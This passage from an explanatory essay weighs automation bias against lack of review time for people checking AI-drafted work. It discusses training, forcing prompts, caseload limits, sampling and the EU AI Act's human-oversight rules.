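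The warning gave people information about errors and also told them to check, so the extra checking doesn't prove that their beliefs had changed. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that everyone in an experiment expects some evaluation, so the reminder of responsibility may have added little. They set the ten-minute limit to imitate a busy workplace, but the recorded times suggest that people used only about six to seven and a half minutes on average. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a warning helps people who are really short of time.

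Letting people experience the machine's failures may work better than warning them about failures. Kupfer and colleagues describe process-control studies in which people who saw the aid make errors during training later relied on it less and checked more. This fits the Berlin finding that one failure affected students more than a run of correct diagnoses. A failure during training shows people what an error looks like and gives them some evidence of how often errors happen, which they can't get from a warning that errors "might occur". Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training does not prevent automation bias, which is compatible with these findings if training reduces the bias without eliminating it.

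The effect of training could fade if the system then works well for months. Kupfer and colleagues suggest deliberately putting errors into a system in use and pointing them out when people overlook them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) similarly suggests regularly injecting simulated anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly people respond. Planting errors would also show an employer what share of errors its reviewers miss, which it can't learn from ordinary drafts unless someone checks them again.

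Even perfect training changes only the reviewer's beliefs. In the earlier example of a 3-minute check, training that corrects the physician's estimate of the error rate gets the physician to check on quiet days but has no effect on busy ones.

### When a remedy for trust uses up time

Training that does work makes people spend longer on each draft. Lijo's mathematical model estimates how much longer. Suppose an error takes an average of 5 minutes to find and 10 minutes to repair, while a missed error wastes 600 minutes. If 10% of drafts contain an error, a reviewer who knows this should check each draft for about 12 minutes, and will miss errors in 0.85% of drafts. A reviewer who wrongly believes the rate is 1% checks for less than a minute and misses errors in 8.5%.

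Correcting this belief would prevent nine-tenths of the missed errors, but it would add 11.5 minutes of checking per draft. A reviewer with a long queue may not have that time, even if the course succeeds in correcting the belief.

Some remedies take time whether or not they change anyone's mind. Suppose a reviewer gets 20 drafts an hour and spends 2.5 minutes on each, for a total of 50 minutes. The employer then requires the reviewer to spend another minute on each draft answering a prompt about why it might be wrong. The same 20 drafts now take 70 minutes, so the reviewer finishes about 17 an hour and has about 23 still waiting after eight hours.

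To clear the queue, the reviewer can spend only 3 minutes on each draft. The prompt takes one of them, which leaves 2 for the draft itself, half a minute less than before. If a shorter check finds 60% of errors instead of 75%, the prompt has to get the reviewer to check a quarter more drafts just to catch as many errors as before, and the additional checks also take time. With only ten drafts an hour, the same prompt would increase the work from 25 minutes to 35, and the reviewer would not have to shorten the checks.

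The employer could avoid the backlog by capping the load at about 14 drafts an hour, which restores the original 50 minutes of work. But it would then need 40% more reviewers for the same number of drafts.

Researchers call prompts of this kind cognitive forcing functions. They interrupt quick acceptance, for instance by making people answer before they see the AI's advice or making them give a reason for accepting it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that the versions that most reduce overreliance tend to frustrate people or feel cumbersome, and that too much disruption can increase mental load and lower performance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three such interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly among people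 who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most.

Very few experiments vary both a remedy and the time available. The essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues comes closest, if we treat starting without the chatbot as a remedy for relying on it too much. People who started without it wrote better essays when they had 30 minutes and worse ones when they had 10. With 30 minutes, they also remembered the source documents better.

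*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on AI support in emergency medicine, draws on the alien puzzles to suggest that advice first may be the better choice under time pressure, because it was faster and about as accurate. That holds if speed and average accuracy matter most. An emergency department that worries most about accepting the AI's worst mistakes might still prefer advice second, which led to less overreliance under the timer.

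To test this directly, researchers could give half the reviewers training that includes AI failures, then assign a heavy caseload to half of each group and a light one to the rest. If over-trust were the main cause of missed errors, the training should help at both caseloads. If it helped only reviewers with a light caseload, the others would need more time to review for the training to help them.

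### Caseloads and minimum review times

The most obvious remedy for lack of time is to give each reviewer less to do. The evidence for it is mostly indirect. For example, patent examiners granted more applications when the office gave them less time for each. After an employer reduces caseloads, checking will probably take some time to improve, because people in the drone and alien experiments kept their hurried habits after the pressure ended.

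The EDPS checklist suggests realistic time frames, a maximum workload for each shift, and no other tasks during oversight work. The last suggestion agrees with the single-task result from the flight simulations. The checklist gives no figures for time or workload, and it is a self-assessment tool rather than evidence that the measures work. It also suggests periodically testing how operators decide without the system. If an employer did this at both light and heavy caseloads, it would have the unaided controls needed to distinguish automation bias from lack of time.

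A minimum review time is cheaper than a lower caseload, and it mainly affects people who would otherwise rush. In a user study, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a 10-second pause after the AI's recommendation whenever a person's trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. The pause reduced inappropriate reliance and made final decisions more accurate. A 10-second delay before the recommendation, with a message that the AI was thinking, did not help when trust was below 5. Both delays were the same length, so waiting alone is not enough, though they were also used at different levels of trust.

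The pause gave people time, but the people who got it were those who trusted the AI most. It may have worked because they had the advice in front of them and nothing else to do. A ten-second pause on each of 20 drafts an hour adds just over three minutes of work, which the reviewer in the backlog example could absorb. A much longer pause would create the same backlog as the one-minute prompt. Reviewers can also wait out a pause without checking anything, as people who had the chatbot from the start seem to have done for much of their extra 20 minutes.

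### Checking only some of the drafts

When there isn't enough time to check every draft properly, an employer can have reviewers check only some. Suppose the reviewers have 20 hours for the 1,000 drafts, enough for 400 checks of 3 minutes, and each check finds 80% of errors. A random 400 drafts contain about 20 of the 50 errors, so the reviewers catch about 16 and miss about 34, slightly more than the 30 that hurried reviewers missed when they checked every draft. If the employer can pick out the riskiest 400 drafts and these contain 40 of the errors, the reviewers catch 32 and miss 18.

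The saving therefore depends on how well someone can tell which drafts are risky. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of cases for one system and 29.6% for the other. The second system needed 96 fewer reviews per 1,000 cases, perhaps because its mistakes were easier to single out. But if people review only the drafts the AI is less confident about, its confident errors may reach the patient unreviewed.

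A random sample is more useful for finding out how often the AI is wrong. In Lijo's example, checking is not worthwhile if fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below that, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. Until then, the employer has no good reason to tell reviewers they can skip the checks.

Sampling approved drafts can also reveal what reviewers miss, but only with a large sample. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example sampling rate for decision logs. If reviewers have missed 30 errors in 1,000 drafts, a 10% sample contains about three of them, far too few to show whether reviewers miss more in busy weeks.

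### Making each check easier

Making errors easier to find helps whether the cause is automation bias or lack of time. If the average time to find an error in Lijo's example falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the well-informed reviewer checks for about 8 minutes instead of 12 and lets through half as many errors. The reviewer who trusts the AI too much also lets through half as many, because each minute of checking finds more. For example, a drafted reply could show the relevant lines of the patient's record beside each medical claim.

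The model assumes that people decide how long to check by weighing the effort against the benefit, which they may not do. But it is consistent with the maze experiments, in which making the AI's mistakes easier to see reduced overreliance more than a higher payment did. The evidence shown beside the draft has to be independent of the AI's argument. In the Google DeepMind study, seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, but seeing the search results and quotations did not.

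Under the same model, a well-informed reviewer would respond to each improvement in the AI's accuracy by checking less, and so would let through no fewer errors until the AI was accurate enough to need no checking. An employer could use the time saved to shorten the queue or to send the reviewer more drafts.

### What the EU's rules assume

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, names automation bias. Its *Article 14* requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to supply them in a way that enables the people who oversee them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output. Overseers must also be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The article does not mention how much time they should have or how many cases they should handle.

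The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Support could include enough time, but the article doesn't define it, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, so a provider could state a maximum caseload there, but it has little commercial reason to do so if customers buy the system to save time.

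*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. *Flow-by-Flow* objects more generally that rules on human review assume reviewers can examine what they approve. It argues that review becomes nominal once reviewers persistently receive more material than they can examine.

For remote biometric identification, the Act also generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If two hurried reviewers each missed 60% of errors, independently of each other, both would miss only 36%, or 18 of the 50 errors in the invented example. Real reviewers often miss the same errors, so the gain would be smaller, and a second reviewer doubles the work. Kupfer and colleagues also cite a flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone to automation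 bias as people working alone. Crews work together, though, so this result may not apply to the separate checks the Act requires.

Official guidance places more emphasis on time. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) advises organisations to give reviewers enough time, and describes cases where they lacked it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could override it, but they had excessive workloads and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

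In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, an automated system matched tax and welfare records to identify people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. Many employees processed its debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. The EDPS says that these employees had the power and understanding to override the system, at least in theory. A course on automation bias would not have changed their targets.

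As of December 2026, neither of the Act's oversight articles applies yet. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. The Annex III uses include recruitment and education, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

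The AI literacy duty already applies to all providers and deployers of AI systems, whether or not the systems are high-risk. Until this summer, they had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. The 2026 regulation, in force since 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, requires them only to take measures that support the development of such literacy. A hospital could probably comply by offering a course on the failings of AI, without reducing the number of drafts each physician has to review.
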